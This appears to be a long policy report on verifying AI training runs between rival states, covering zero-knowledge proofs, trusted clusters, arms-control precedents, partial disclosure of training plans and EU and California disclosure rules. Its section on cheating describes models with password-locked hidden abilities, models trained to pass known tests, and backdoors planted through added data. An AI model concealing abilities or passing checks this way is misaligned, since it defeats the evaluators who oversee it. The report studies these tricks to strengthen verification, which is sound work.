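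These options differ in security as well as price. Checking 1,000 full steps, as in the calculation above, would cost about $14 million. Checking only ten would give the Verifier about a 10 per cent chance of choosing a false step if 1 per cent of the steps were false. The smaller checks improve on that only when they happen to cover the operation that the Prover falsified.

The estimate also includes 81 TB of storage for the weights from the latest 100 steps, but the Verifier chooses steps from the whole run after it ends. Keeping the weights from 100,000 steps would take about 81,000 TB. The Prover could instead replay steps exactly from checkpoints, or the Verifier could audit the run in short windows during training.

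### Measured and estimated parts

The paper's title claims more than its evidence supports. It does include measurements of deterministic training, on a Llama model with 7 billion weights and eight H100 GPUs. Making training deterministic slowed it by 1.6 per cent with texts of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2 per cent with texts of 8,192. Tests of communication between GPUs also showed a problem with splitting single operations across the GPUs in one machine. For large messages, the settings that made the results repeatable cut communication speed by 64 to 89 per cent. The paper proposes new software to fix this.

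The number of constraints per operation, the proving speed and the final amount of computation needed for hashing are estimates. The complete system has not been built, and the worked example, a two-layer network, exists only on paper. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the gradient calculation in native floating-point arithmetic for a model with even a million weights. The authors call this the riskiest of their 13 open problems and say failure to solve it would mean redesigning the protocol. Another open problem is that there is no standard way to match the bytes on a network cable with the numbers in the model.

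Accidental hardware errors are also a problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that faulty chips would silently corrupt between 100 and 1,000 calculations in a run of this size. If an honest Prover reran an affected step, the results would not match the recorded hashes. But if the Verifier excused such mismatches, a dishonest Prover could pass off deliberate changes as chip faults.

They expect a usable proof of concept in about three years, and therefore argue against waiting for special verification chips. They estimate that such chips would take six to ten years to design, certify and install, and a few companies would own the designs. Openly designed chips would avoid dependence on those companies but would take even longer, because countries would have to agree on them.

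The comparison is somewhat unfair because their own design depends on network taps that can hash more than 400 gigabits per second, and no open, verified tap of this kind exists. But a tap is much simpler than an AI chip, and developers could keep their existing GPUs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* is more cautious. Its tentative plan relies on the isolated computers described earlier, and zero-knowledge proofs are the alternative if they mature.

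The design also covers only part of current practice. It assumes a dense model, one that uses all its weights on every token, trained in a single data centre. Many recent models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, use only a small part of their weights for each token, and which part depends on the text. The Prover would also have to commit to which weights were used for each token. For reinforcement learning, the paper suggests starting with tasks that a program can mark, because the proof can then include the marking.

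### What remains outside the proof

A commitment fixes the data but does not show that the Prover has described them truthfully. If the manifest lists a pirated novel as licensed news, the proof will still show that training complied with the licence labels. A proof can include a public classifier that screens the hidden data, but a Prover who knows the classifier can rewrite forbidden material until it passes.

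The initial weights present the same difficulty. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proves that training started from the committed weights, but does not yet prove that those weights were random rather than already trained. A proof of one run also does not reveal other runs, so the Verifier has to look for them with the hardware evidence described in the previous section.

The Verifier also needs to know that the model in use is the one the proof covers. Garg and colleagues suggest also asking for a proof that a given answer came from the committed weights. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the fastest system for this takes up to 15 minutes per pass through a model with 13 billion weights, so it would suit occasional checks on a deployed model.

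A proof in whole numbers applies to the published weights only if the Prover trained in whole numbers. If the Prover trained in floating-point arithmetic and converted the calculation afterwards, the proof describes a slightly different run that ends at slightly different weights. Proofs of native floating-point arithmetic avoid this mismatch, but they need separate constraints for each type of chip because chips round differently.

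Developers could remove much of the problem by training with 8-bit integers and exact sums. The shortcut for matrix products would then work, and proofs would require much less computation. No frontier developer does this for a whole pretraining run, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

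## The conflict between transparency and security

Zero-knowledge proofs cannot yet cover a frontier model, so a training plan can be checked only if some person or machine outside the Prover's control reads it. This creates a transparency-security tradeoff, because what a party must reveal to prove compliance may also make it less secure. Governments face the same tradeoff in weapons inspections. An inspector who comes to count missiles also sees how soldiers guard the base and what else they keep there.

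### Why arms control is rare

In 2016, countries spent about 2.2 per cent of world economic output on their armed forces. Rivals could often keep the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to limits, yet they seldom do. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this insufficient because a government could remove the fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, and they ask why governments refuse to do so.

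In their model, a Prover may secretly build weapons and a Verifier watches for signs of it. If we leave out a factor that discounts future benefits, the Prover keeps the agreement as long as

λG − k ≤ [λ + τ(1 − λ)] · S

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to build the weapons succeeds within a given period, G is what success would be worth, and k is the cost of trying. S is the largest reward for compliance that the Verifier can offer, and τ is the chance that the Verifier detects an attempt before it succeeds. The Prover loses the reward whether the Verifier detects the attempt early or sees the finished weapons.

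Suppose λ is 10 per cent, k is 1 and S is 10. The Verifier then needs a 44 per cent chance of detecting each attempt if success is worth 60, and a 78 per cent chance if it is worth 90. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Their security requirement sets a maximum, above which the Verifier learns so much that it would gain more by attacking or rearming than by keeping the agreement. If the minimum is 44 per cent and the maximum is 30, no level of inspection can meet both requirements. If inspections revealed only whether the other side was complying, there would be no maximum, and in the model the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

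Some agreements need no inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspectors, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to protect it from Germany.

Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had suspended its weapons programmes in the 1990s. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons to hide.

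The United States and the Soviet Union avoided this problem in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The Americans first proposed inspecting any missile site at any time, then realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. They later devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory. It showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the other missiles made there.

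A few cases can't show how often the tradeoff determines the outcome, and Coe and Vaynman chose these cases to test their theory. But the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

### What a training plan gives away

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how a technology's civilian uses affect arms control, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies that work to AI. A missile silo is easy to recognise and stands apart from civilian industry, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons in a factory full of trade secrets. Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers, scientists and the military. Records that show whether a training run stayed below a limit could also reveal how quickly a country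 can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are.

Better monitoring may not resolve this conflict because, as Daley points out, an AI system able to spot a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records, including old ones. A Prover that fears this will hand over less, which leaves the Verifier with more doubt and a reason to demand more access. Technical experts cannot settle how much doubt is acceptable. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

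Disclosing a training plan is riskier than letting an inspector see a missile. The inspector can't build a missile just from seeing one, but a rival with the complete plan and enough chips can produce nearly the same model. The harm from a partial leak depends on which parts of the plan get out.

| What leaks | What a rival gains | What the rival still needs | How easily it gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
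| Weights | The finished model, to use, alter or search for weaknesses | Chips to run it | Terabytes of data, so a slow connection delays theft |
| Algorithms | Better or cheaper training for all its future models | Data and a training cluster | Staff can remember the main ideas |
| Data | Material for its own models, and any secrets in the text | Algorithms and a training cluster | Tens of terabytes, but a list of sources is short |
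| The complete plan | The means to recreate the model and improve on it | A training cluster | About as large as the data |

Stolen weights lose value as newer models appear, but until then they can do serious damage because a thief can train away the safeguards. Stolen algorithms remain useful for longer, and they also make verification harder because a secret project with better algorithms needs fewer chips.

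Leaked data can also harm people outside the dispute, such as patients whose records a developer used. If the model is for military use, the data may reveal its purpose and its blind spots. A list of the websites the developer collects text from would show an attacker where to plant misleading material. *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) notes that sceptics of transparency have objected on grounds of privacy, trade secrets, innovation, system security, national defence and public safety. A developer who kept the weights secret but published the complete training plan would avoid few of these harms.

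### Letting a machine read the plan

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that countries could verify rules about AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They conclude this even though they assume that developers can spread training over many small sites, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and spies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may cover even that work. They are much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI in weapons.

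Their method resembles the missile sensor, in that a machine examines the secret and reports only whether it complies. Applied to a training plan, it would work roughly like this:

1. Before training, the Prover gives the Verifier a hash of the plan. During training, the chips or devices on the network produce hashes of the data, code and checkpoints.
2. The two sides agree on the checks and review the software that will run them. The Verifier can keep some test material secret, but commits to it with a hash.
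3. The Prover brings its files to a trusted cluster, an isolated set of computers that both sides have inspected. The cluster hashes the files and rejects any that do not match the earlier hashes.
4. The cluster runs the checks. It might search the data for forbidden material, add up the computation, or replay some segments of training.
5. The cluster reports pass or fail and nothing else.
6. The cluster erases its memory while both sides watch.

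Some recent chips, such as NVIDIA's H100, already have "confidential computing" features that let two parties run a joint calculation without seeing each other's data. Because secure chips have the weaknesses described earlier, Harack and colleagues also propose that both sides inspect the hardware and then monitor it continuously.

#### Where to put the cluster

If the trusted cluster is in the Prover's country, the Prover could steal the Verifier's secret tests or tamper with the results, while a cluster in the Verifier's country could expose the Prover's training plan. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre in a third country that is not closely allied with either side. Nothing would enter or leave without both sides' consent. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every device with memory if somebody attacked the building.

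Countries could also do the training itself in neutral data centres. The files would then never have to travel, and a country that broke the agreement could lose the chips it had placed there. But few governments would want their most valuable computers abroad, so a small building used only for checks seems a more realistic start.

Harack and colleagues think construction could begin immediately, but say that some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. Disconnecting the building from all networks would make theft harder, but it would also make it harder for the two governments to watch the building from outside, because cameras and sensors need a way to send out their readings. Harack and colleagues think AI verification depends heavily on whether such a centre is feasible.

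#### When people have to look

Automatic checks will sometimes give unclear results, and a human expert may notice a trick that the software misses. Human inspection has commercial precedents at Microsoft and Huawei, which let governments examine their source code under tight physical controls. However, such controls cannot stop experts from remembering what they saw.

Harack and colleagues would let experts see only the parts of the plan that the Prover agrees to show, and send out only a yes or no for each judgement. They suggest that an expert could signal the answer with a flag that observers can see from far outside the building. Afterwards, the expert might have to avoid jobs with governments and leading AI companies for some years. In an extreme case, the expert might have to live at an isolated site for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable except in a crisis.

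A series of yes-or-no answers can also reveal a lot. Twenty well-chosen questions are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million. The Verifier could gradually reconstruct the Prover's method by asking whether its code uses one technique, then another. The agreement therefore has to limit the number of questions as well as the length of the answers. Daley adds a requirement called filterability, which means the Prover should be able to check what the Verifier's equipment collected, kept and passed on without trusting the inspectors' promises.

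#### Revealing the plan later

The Prover can also put information in escrow. It hashes each part of the record separately, gives the Verifier the hashes, and reveals the contents after an agreed delay or in response to a challenge. An agreement might start with a delay of two years and shorten it as the parties gain confidence. A hash is safer to hand over than an encrypted copy, which a future computer might decrypt, because the hash does not contain the file.

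Delay helps most with secrets that lose their value over time. Harack and colleagues suggest publishing algorithms after a few years, once openly available models have caught up, and sooner for the largest models. But a hash does not show that a record is true, so the Verifier needs to open some records early, preferably at random, or a lie might go unnoticed for the whole delay. Escrow is also a poor way to stop a dangerous model. As Daley observes, discovering a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model is informative, but it comes too late to serve as a warning.

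### How each side could still cheat

Harack and colleagues describe several ways to abuse even a well-guarded cluster. The Prover could submit training code that hides some of the model's abilities behind a password, so that the model seems harmless in every test. Someone who read the code closely might notice, but the code is often what the Prover most wants to protect. The Prover could also train the model to pass any test it knew about, so the Verifier wants to keep some tests secret.

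Secret tests let the Verifier cheat too. Under the pretext of a safety check, it could test whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, and so learn how to hide from the model. To prevent this, the Prover needs some way to check the tests. It might use a second program, but then the Verifier has to trust that program, and so on.

Harack and colleagues offer partial remedies. Experts from neutral countries could examine both sides' secret material. The cluster could replace part of a secret test with a public version and see whether the result changes sharply, which would suggest that the test does something other than what its owner declared. The Prover could refuse any test it found suspicious, but a refusal might look like an admission of guilt. They say that a robust solution is beyond the scope of their work.

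Running two independent systems would make cheating harder. If a Prover has a 20 per cent chance of evading one and a 5 per cent chance of evading the other, its chance of evading both is 1 per cent. But each system may leak something that the other does not, so running both could leave the Prover more exposed.

### Publishing nearly everything

The AI Futures Project recommends what it calls total research transparency as part of Plan A, its proposed deal between the United States and China. Under this plan, the public could see almost all the code, algorithms and experiments of the leading AI projects, and anyone could buy time in the research data centres to experiment on unfinished models. The weights, much of the training data and some hyperparameters would stay in a database that no human could read directly.

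To protect the weights, the data centres would send out only about one megabyte per second and keep a public record of everything they sent. The weights of the hypothetical trillion-weight model described earlier take up about 2 TB without the optimiser state. Copying them at that rate would take 23 days, even if the thief used the whole connection.

The project compares this with two more secretive arrangements. Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a guarded site but can still go home, and American and Chinese auditors work alongside them and send out redacted reports. Under the strictest arrangement, which the project calls algorithmic security, researchers and auditors live on site and cannot send out any information about their work. In all three, finished models go to other data centres so that the public can use them.

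| Arrangement | What outsiders learn about the research | Estimated share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, algorithms and experiments | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Redacted reports, and whatever researchers remember | About 47% |
| Sealed sites | Almost nothing | About 14% |

The first figure is below 100 per cent because some progress comes from better datasets, which would stay inside. The project describes all three figures as very rough guesses, says that its members are not security experts, and invites better forecasts. The comparison between the first two matters most. If sending researchers home gives away 47 per cent, redacting the reports gives up a lot of public scrutiny for a modest gain in secrecy, but filtered transparency looks considerably better if researchers pass on much less.

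The project accepts that its proposal would help secret projects, but considers bad regulation the bigger concern. A government that wants to know whether a training method is safe now has to ask the companies that use it. If the research were public, academics and competitors could point out mistakes, and many more people could work on making AI safe. Companies would have less reason to race for better algorithms, since their rivals would get them immediately. Cheating would be harder because nobody could predict what analyses the public would run on the records. A company or government would also find it harder to train a model to be secretly loyal to it.

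The project also lists drawbacks. Companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, since they could not keep the results private. Leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose the plan. The METR employee who described having to justify every question to AI companies likes the idea but expects the world to settle for outside auditors, because under full openness the companies would lose their trade secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

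### Objections to openness

Some critics would rather treat research on AI algorithms as governments treat nuclear weapons design, with severe penalties for spreading it. They fear that somebody will find a far more efficient way to train models, and that no limit on chips could then contain it. Defenders of Plan A reply that the plan does try to slow such research and to have most progress come from larger training runs, which are easier to monitor. This reduces the number of new secrets that could leak, but companies would still have to publish the ones they already have.

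In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring those above 10²². The ban would cover a run the size of that for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, which they estimate took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. They would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Publishing better algorithms would undermine the limit, because people could then train more capable models without exceeding it.

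A ban would leave no frontier training plans to inspect, but transparency and security would still conflict, because inspectors would have to find chips, monitor how people use them, and interview researchers about forbidden work. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their proposal, but consider the leaks worth accepting to avoid the risk of human extinction.

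Another objection is that transparency does not settle disputes about what it reveals. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* welcomes public knowledge of how companies train their models, but objects that Plan A has no procedure for deciding what to forbid. In the scenario, a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout" decides. The critic doubts that either government would make its economy so vulnerable to its main rival without knowing the rules in advance. One of Plan A's authors replied that openness would be a significant improvement even if governments had to settle disputes case by case, and offered to adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one.

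Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the plan's individual authors give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening and estimate a chance of about 48 per cent that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If a deal fails, a country can take back its chips but not the algorithms it has revealed. A trusted cluster or an escrow with a long delay would let it keep more of its secrets than openness would.

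Even total research transparency would not give the public a complete training plan, because much of the data and some of the settings would stay hidden. Outsiders could study the method and look for dangerous practices, but an exact replay would still have to happen inside the data centre.

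## What partial plans can establish

Few Provers will ever hand over a complete training plan. Harack and colleagues say that a plan with parts missing, such as one with the data but not the algorithm, might still be useful for regulation, and that governments would be much more likely to accept an agreement that required less sensitive information. They leave the subject to future research, so for now, answers about what partial plans can establish have to come mostly from how training works.

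How much a Verifier needs to see depends on the rule it wants to enforce. Harack and colleagues list some possible rules: a ban on data that could help people build weapons, a ban on reinforcement learning methods that produce agents able to plan far ahead, a requirement that new models start from verifiably random weights, and a limit on computation. Each rule concerns one part of the plan, so a Verifier enforcing only the limit on computation doesn't need to read the data.

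| What the Prover discloses | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| A hash of the plan | A plan revealed later is the one the Prover fixed on that date | The plan obeys the rules |
| Total computation | The run stayed below a limit | The data contained nothing forbidden |
| A summary of the data | The Prover admits to using a certain source | The Prover did not use a certain document |
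| Hashes of every data item | No exact copy of a certain document is on the list | No paraphrase of it is on the list |
| Code and settings without data | The training program contains no banned technique | The model did not learn from banned material |
| Data without code and settings | The declared data contain no banned material, even reworded | The run stayed below a limit on computation |
| Everything but the seed and data order | The recipe produces models of about this quality | The recipe produced this model |
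| Everything | The plan produces exactly this model | The Prover trained no other model |

Most of these claims depend on evidence that the run used what the Prover disclosed. A list of harmless data proves nothing if the chips processed other data, so the Verifier still needs replays, chip records or one of the other checks described earlier.

### Hashes, totals and summaries

A hash becomes useful only when the Prover reveals the plan or lets a trusted cluster read it. Until then, the Prover can publish hashes of several plans for the same run, some with the forbidden data and some without, and later reveal whichever suits it. To prevent this, the Verifier can accept only one hash per run and require it before the run starts.

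The total amount of computation limits the size of the model and the amount of data, but does not determine either. For a model that uses all its weights on every token, a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights and D the number of tokens. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, and computing the gradient takes about twice as much work again, which gives the factor of 6. A run of 10²⁵ operations could therefore produce a model with 100 billion weights trained on about 17 trillion tokens, or one with 400 billion weights trained on about 4 trillion.

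The formula is more useful when the numbers come from different sources. Suppose a Prover declares 100 billion weights and 5 trillion tokens, which should take 3 × 10²⁴ operations, but meters in its data centre indicate 10²⁵. The other 7 × 10²⁴ might have gone into failed runs, reinforcement learning or an undeclared model, and the Verifier can ask the Prover to explain the difference. This only works if the Prover declares a fairly precise token count.

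A data summary gives outsiders leads to follow. If it is false, a court or regulator may be able to punish the Prover. But the summary cannot establish whether the Prover used a particular article, because a description like "news websites, 2015 to 2025" fits thousands of collections.

### Code without data, and data without code

A Verifier who sees the code and settings can look for banned techniques and for instructions that don't belong in a training program, such as one that swaps the weights partway through. Outsiders could also try the method on their own data, which competitors would want to do.

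However, the line between code and data is blurry. In reinforcement learning, whether a model learns to plan far ahead depends heavily on its tasks and the programs that grade them, and a developer may well store both as data. A Verifier enforcing a ban on training for long-term planning would have to see both.

A Verifier who has the data but not the code can search the data for forbidden material in any wording and work out which subjects the model could have learned about. The Verifier cannot tell how much computation the run needed, because the same data could train a model with a billion weights or a trillion, in one pass or five. If the Prover committed to a random training order beforehand and also reveals it, the Verifier can link the data to the finished model using Kuditipudi and colleagues' test for traces of that order. The test needs access to the model but not to the training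 code.

### Similar models and the same model

Someone who has everything but the seed and the exact order of the data can repeat the training procedure but will end up with a different model. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues measured how much such models differ. They took EleutherAI's Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and trained each size nine more times with the same code, settings and 300-billion-token collection. They changed only the seeds that determine the initial weights and which data goes into each batch. Including the originals, they had ten models of each size.

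Models of the same size mostly got similar scores on multiple-choice tests. Only two of the fifty models stood out. Both were of the largest size, and their loss had spiked during training. Tests of how the models represent grammar and meaning internally also gave similar results across seeds.

The models' individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between models with Cohen's kappa:

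κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two models always give the same answer and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. It peaked at about 0.7 between models with different seeds after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, then settled at around 0.5. On questions with four options, two models would agree by chance about a quarter of the time, so a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to about 62 questions in 100.

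If a Verifier trains its own model from a plan that omits the seed, and that model scores as well as the Prover's, then the recipe can produce a model of that quality. But the Prover might have used another recipe that works equally well, or added some data to plant a backdoor. Comparing the two models' answers or weights would not reveal this. Honestly trained models can disagree on more than a third of the questions, and separately trained models end up with weights that are far apart.

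A difference in scores would not prove cheating, because two of the ten largest models in PolyPythias were outliers despite honest training. A Verifier could train ten models and see whether the Prover's falls within their range. That might catch a large departure from the plan, but it would take ten times the compute of the original run. It is also unclear how much frontier models vary between runs. The PolyPythias models are much smaller, and van der Wal and colleagues mention that another group trained ten models with 7 billion weights but has not released the checkpoints.

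A seed is only a few bytes long and adds little to what a competitor could do with the rest of the plan. A Prover willing to disclose everything else therefore has no obvious commercial reason to withhold the seed, though it may not have recorded it. If the later steps involve no further random choices, such as dropout, a replay can start from a checkpoint. This partly makes up for a lost seed, but the training before the checkpoint would remain unexplained.

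### Reproducible builds

Software developers have long had a similar problem. People can read a program's source code, but they install a file of machine instructions that a compiler made from it. An intruder on the computer that runs the compiler can add a backdoor to this file without changing the source code. Comparing the file with a freshly compiled copy often can't show whether this has happened, because two copies may differ even if nobody has tampered with either. For example, compilers and packaging tools insert the date or the name of a folder, or combine files in the order the disk lists them.

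In a reproducible build, the developers remove these variations so that the same source code and tools always produce the same file. Volunteers can then compile the program themselves and compare hashes. The Tor Project, which makes a browser for anonymous use, and Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, both started working on this in 2013. Debian records the exact versions of the tools used to build a package in an accompanying file, which serves much the same purpose as the settings in a training plan.

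Open-1B is in effect a reproducible build of a language model, but the method is harder to apply to AI in general. A different build date changes a few bytes of a program, and an expert can often see that nothing else has changed, but training with a different random seed changes practically every weight in a model. Most programs compile in minutes or hours on one computer, so many people can check them, while few organisations could repeat a large training run. Debian's source code is also public, whereas a company that keeps its source code secret has to let a chosen outsider rebuild the program in private, much as a Prover would use a trusted cluster.

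Reproducible builds also cannot show that the source material is harmless. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. The attacker had put malicious code into the official package of source files, so anyone who rebuilt the program from that package could have reproduced the backdoor. Similarly, replaying a training run cannot show that the training data is free of poisoning.

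### Proving that documents were not used

Suppose a regulator has a collection of 2,000 papers on making viruses more contagious, and a developer must show that it did not train on them. The developer's dataset contains a billion documents, which it wants to keep secret. Using hashes, the two sides could proceed like this:

1. Before training, the developer hashes every document, sorts the hashes in numerical order, builds a Merkle tree over the sorted list and publishes the top hash.
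2. The regulator hashes its 2,000 papers and sends the hashes to the developer.
3. For each paper, the developer shows the two entries in its list between which the paper's hash would fall. It adds the thirty or so hashes that tie each entry to the tree.
4. The regulator confirms that the two entries are next to each other. If they are, the paper's hash is not in the list.

With two-digit hashes, the sorted list might be 07, 23, 41, 65, 88. A paper with the hash 52 would fall between 41 and 65. The developer shows that these are the third and fourth entries, so 52 is not in the list. For all 2,000 papers, the evidence would be about 4 MB, and neither side would have to show the other a document.

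The method fails if the list is not sorted, because the developer could then put 52 at the end. Somebody has to check the whole list, perhaps in a trusted cluster or with a zero-knowledge proof. The developer could also publish all the hashes, which would take 32 GB. Authors could then look for their own work, but competitors could test for any document they had, and anyone could guess short or predictable entries.

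The developer and the regulator also have to agree on what to hash. Van der Wal and colleagues explain that the software behind Pythia shuffles the documents and then joins them into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so each seed produces different sequences. Hashes of these sequences wouldn't match anything in the regulator's collection, even if the developer had used all 2,000 papers. The developer therefore has to hash whole documents before the software joins them, and prove that the sequences contain those documents and nothing else.

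#### Edited copies

Even an honest developer could have a banned paper without getting a match. A copy from a website might have a different header from the publisher's version, or a stray hyphen where a line used to end, and either would change the hash completely. Converting the text to lower case and removing punctuation and spaces before hashing removes some of these differences.

Hashing short passages, as Training Witnesses does, is more robust. A 1,000-word paper contains 993 overlapping passages of eight words. Changing a word in the middle affects only the eight passages that contain it, so the other 985 still match. But a developer trying to evade detection could change every eighth word. Every passage would contain a changed word, so none would match, even though 875 of the 1,000 words were the same. Shorter passages would be harder to evade, but common phrases would cause false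 alarms.

The developer could also have a language model paraphrase the papers, translate them or turn them into questions and answers. These versions could keep the content without sharing any eight-word passage with the original. To find them, a program has to check whether each document in the data is too close in meaning to a banned one. A strict threshold will flag legitimate textbooks, while a loose one will miss some paraphrases.

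Hashes of whole documents let the developer prove only that its declared data contain no identical copy of the papers, while hashes of passages let it prove that no document shares eight consecutive words with them. Either might satisfy an author worried about verbatim copying, but a government that wants to keep the knowledge itself out of the model would need a method that examines the content of the data.

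### What the law already requires

The European Union and California both require developers to disclose parts of how they trained their models, but neither requires enough detail for anyone to replay the training.

#### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model on the European market to publish a summary of the model's training content, even if the model is free and open. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. The summary covers pretraining and post-training, and developers must post it on their websites by the time they release the model. For models released before August 2025, developers have until August 2027.

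The developer reports the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Choi and colleagues' small GPT-2 run, with 8.8 billion tokens, would fall into the same box as a run with a thousand times as many. A range this broad can't be used to check the total computation. The Commission also decided not to ask for the exact mix of sources, to protect trade secrets.

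The template requires more detail about where the data came from. Developers have to name large public datasets and list the top 10 per cent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Smaller companies can list 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If a developer trained on the output of another company's model, it has to name the model. For data licensed from rights holders, developers only have to disclose that they have licences and whether these cover text, images, sound or video.

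A small literary magazine that wants to know whether a developer used its stories may not find the answer in the summary. A developer that scraped two million domains has to name only the 200,000 that supplied the most text. The stories might also have reached the developer through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The template treats that as a public dataset, so the developer would not have to list the magazine's domain. The Commission recommends that developers answer questions about unlisted domains, but they don't have to.

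The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly and demand corrections, but it will not check whether the developer used specific works. Fines can reach 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, although the EU has delayed some other parts of the Act.

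#### The EU's confidential documentation

Regulators can obtain more information than the public can. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a Model Documentation Form, which covers the model's architecture and design, training methods, data sources and energy use, according to the news site The Decoder. The AI Act also requires developers to document the number of weights, the number of data points and the computation used for training. If these figures are precise, the AI Office could check whether they are consistent with each other, which it cannot do with the public summary.

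Companies that build products on a model automatically receive the parts of the form meant for them. The AI Office and national authorities see their parts only on request. Requests must go through the AI Office and state their legal basis and purpose.

The AI Office can also demand access to the model, so it can test the model and look for contradictions in the documents, but it cannot replay any training from descriptions and totals alone. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), advises developers to keep their documentation complete, up to date and internally consistent. This is sensible because an inconsistency is probably the easiest fault for the Office to find.

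#### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish information about their training data since 1 January 2026. The current text, available as AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)* (2025), requires a "high-level summary" covering twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the rough number of data points, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer used synthetic data, and when it collected and first used the data. The law covers generative AI systems released since 2022, but exempts those made solely for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government.

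Developers have a lot of freedom in how they answer. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* says it is unclear whether a phrase like "a large corpus of internet text and images" would be enough. According to another law firm, Ervin Cohen & Jessup, the bill originally required a description of each dataset, but legislators softened this because they recognised that the choice of datasets might itself be a trade secret.

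The results are therefore vague. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI newsletter, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure, which covers all the company's systems together and sorts the data into broad groups such as public material, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. An illustrator might learn from such a summary where to look next, but not whether a particular drawing was in the data.

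AB 2013 doesn't provide for audits or penalties. Popular AI reports that California would probably enforce it through the state's general unfair competition law, and that the state justice department has asked for money to monitor compliance. Without a way to inspect the data, officials would find it much easier to spot a missing summary than a false one.

Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging even these modest requirements in court. It argues that the law forces it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and that even a partial account of its sources could give rivals useful information. California replies that it asks only for factual, high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to block the law and criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails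 to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. At the hearing, one of its judges asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. A ruling for xAI could make it harder for any American state to demand something closer to a training plan.

The EU and California could make their summaries more useful by also requiring a hash of the complete list of training data, which neither the EU template nor AB 2013 requires. A properly made hash would give competitors no useful information, but a court that later obtained the list could use the hash to check whether the developer had altered the list since publishing the summary.

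### Approving a plan before the run

Developers may file all these disclosures after training has finished, when a regulator can no longer prevent a forbidden run. Harack and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement called model-specific training licensing, which would work roughly like this:

1. The Prover submits a complete training plan, and a privacy-preserving program checks whether it complies with the rules.
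2. If it does, a licensing authority issues a signed licence that is valid only together with that plan.
3. The chips stay locked until they receive the licence and the plan.
4. If the data or settings differ from the plan during training, the chips refuse to continue or record the difference for inspectors.

The program would examine the whole plan, but the authority's staff could still be shown only part of it.

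Harack and colleagues call the mechanism speculative. They think manufacturers could add basic licences to future chips, but are less sure that anyone can design hardware that holds a run to its plan. Existing confidential computing could achieve something similar, but it might be harder to secure than a purpose-built mechanism because it serves many purposes. The system would also have to tolerate some mismatches, because errors are bound to occur among tens of thousands of chips.

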